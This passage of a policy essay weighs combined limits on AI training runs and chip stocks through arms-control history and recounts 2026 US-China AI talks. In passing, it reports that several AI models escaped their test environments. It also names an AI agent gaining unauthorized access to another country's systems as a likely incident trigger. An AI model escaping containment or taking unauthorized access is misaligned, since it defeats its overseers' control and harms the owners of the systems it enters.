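If only one kind of limit applies, companies can shift their efforts to what it doesn't cover. Under a training cap, they can spend their money on inference and small experiments, and under a chip ceiling, they can work on better methods. Combining the limits closes off some of these alternatives.

The Washington treaty limited both the size and the total tonnage of battleships but only the size of cruisers, and the competition moved to cruisers. For AI, a chip ceiling would support a training cap by restricting the experiments and research agents that make permitted runs more capable. The training cap would stop a party from using all its permitted chips for one very large run.

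Dudzinsky and Digby, who studied conventional weapons for RAND, thought the United States might find combined limits on quality and numbers more acceptable in some respects than a complete ban on a performance category. A combined limit restricts how many weapons may have a certain quality. For example, the Vladivostok agreement allowed each side 1,320 missiles with MIRVs.

An AI treaty could similarly let each side conduct two supervised runs a year above the normal cap. Governments might accept this more readily than a complete ban, because valuable projects could still go ahead. Inspectors would also have a short list of runs to watch closely. But the quota would restrain far less than the limit on MIRVs, since the owner of each resulting model could run as many copies as its chips allowed.

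The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s aimed to stop both qualitative and quantitative competition. Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and new delivery systems. The proposal was easy to explain and required no new ratio of forces, because each side would stop where it was. The Reagan administration objected that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages and leave the Soviet Union little reason to negotiate reductions. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the two governments never agreed to a freeze.

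An AI freeze would have the same attraction. It would also meet the same objection, this time from the country that is behind, because it would lock in an American lead in chips and models. It would lose its effect faster than a nuclear freeze, because software improvements would keep raising what a fixed stock of chips could do.

The three main parts of the MIRI draft support one another. Chip monitoring makes secret runs harder, the training cap restrains new models, and the research restrictions slow the development of methods that would make the cap obsolete. The draft's main gap is that it sets no firm limit on the total number of chips.

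Adding a stock ceiling would take little extra inspection, because the parties already have to report where their chips are and how many they have. It would be much harder politically, because the draft currently applies the same numbers to the United States and China, and a ceiling would force them to negotiate one of the ratios in the table. A limit on the growth of each side's stock might be easier to agree on, but it would preserve the American advantage.

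Huntington would probably have objected to the whole package. He thought that a narrow agreement is more likely to succeed because governments can foresee its effect on the balance of power, and that states should still have a harmless way to compete. His advice is weaker for AI, where no form of competition is clearly harmless. If governments cannot agree on the whole package, a training cap with monitoring is the better first step against dangerous new models, because monitoring also gives them the chip counts they would need to set a ceiling later.

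### What companies and governments wanted in 2026

In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower frontier development after several models escaped their test environments, as Goldstein and Salib (2026) recount in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. The news agency ANI reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Coordination on pace could lead to a training cap, but the proposal as reported includes no numerical limit on training or chips.

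Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, went further and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA. President Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called it almost completely good, though he said people had to watch it and be careful. His administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so its "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China covers more than the superintelligence that the MIRI draft is meant to prevent.

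Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not agree to a slower pace if the deal keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual agreement. The most obvious way to throttle Chinese AI is to restrict its chip supply. The United States would then be using a quantitative limit that it controls to obtain a qualitative limit that both sides accept.

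The threat has some force, because China has far less computing capacity and depends partly on foreign chips. But it works only if China believes that restraint will lead to looser restrictions, and each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to replace American chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Nvidia H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips. A threat to withhold the H200 would therefore have limited effect.

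Chips abroad may provide more leverage. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In his comments after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent presented American leadership as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and did not offer to lift the restrictions in return for a slower pace.

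Official talks between the two countries have been more modest. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to continue talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* gives a similar account from the Chinese foreign ministry.

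Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that these measures are not arms control because they do not restrain innovation or change the balance of power, and they include no way to verify or enforce them. Lonergan compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation.

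Even the incident channel needs a threshold. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. One likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to systems in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He says any deal is complicated because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This is almost the situation Huntington considered safe, and it shows that the conditions that keep a race peaceful can also prolong it.

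Bessent said that before the next summit, the United States and China expected to exchange practices for evaluating and testing models prior to release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods could eventually help negotiators adjust a training cap or define a dangerous capability. They would be useful even if the two countries never agreed on any limit.

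Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major operation should begin without them. VOA notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, which is a broader and vaguer commitment. In 2024 the two countries had already agreed in writing on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that principle to other major military actions, but neither government has explained which actions count as major.

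The meeting did not settle the dispute over chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The AI dialogue was due to continue separately. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a round for 27 November and were preparing it through their existing trade talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had led the first round in September. It is unconfirmed whether the November round took place as planned or produced anything. The announced agenda covered risks, testing and incident reports, but no limits on training or chips.
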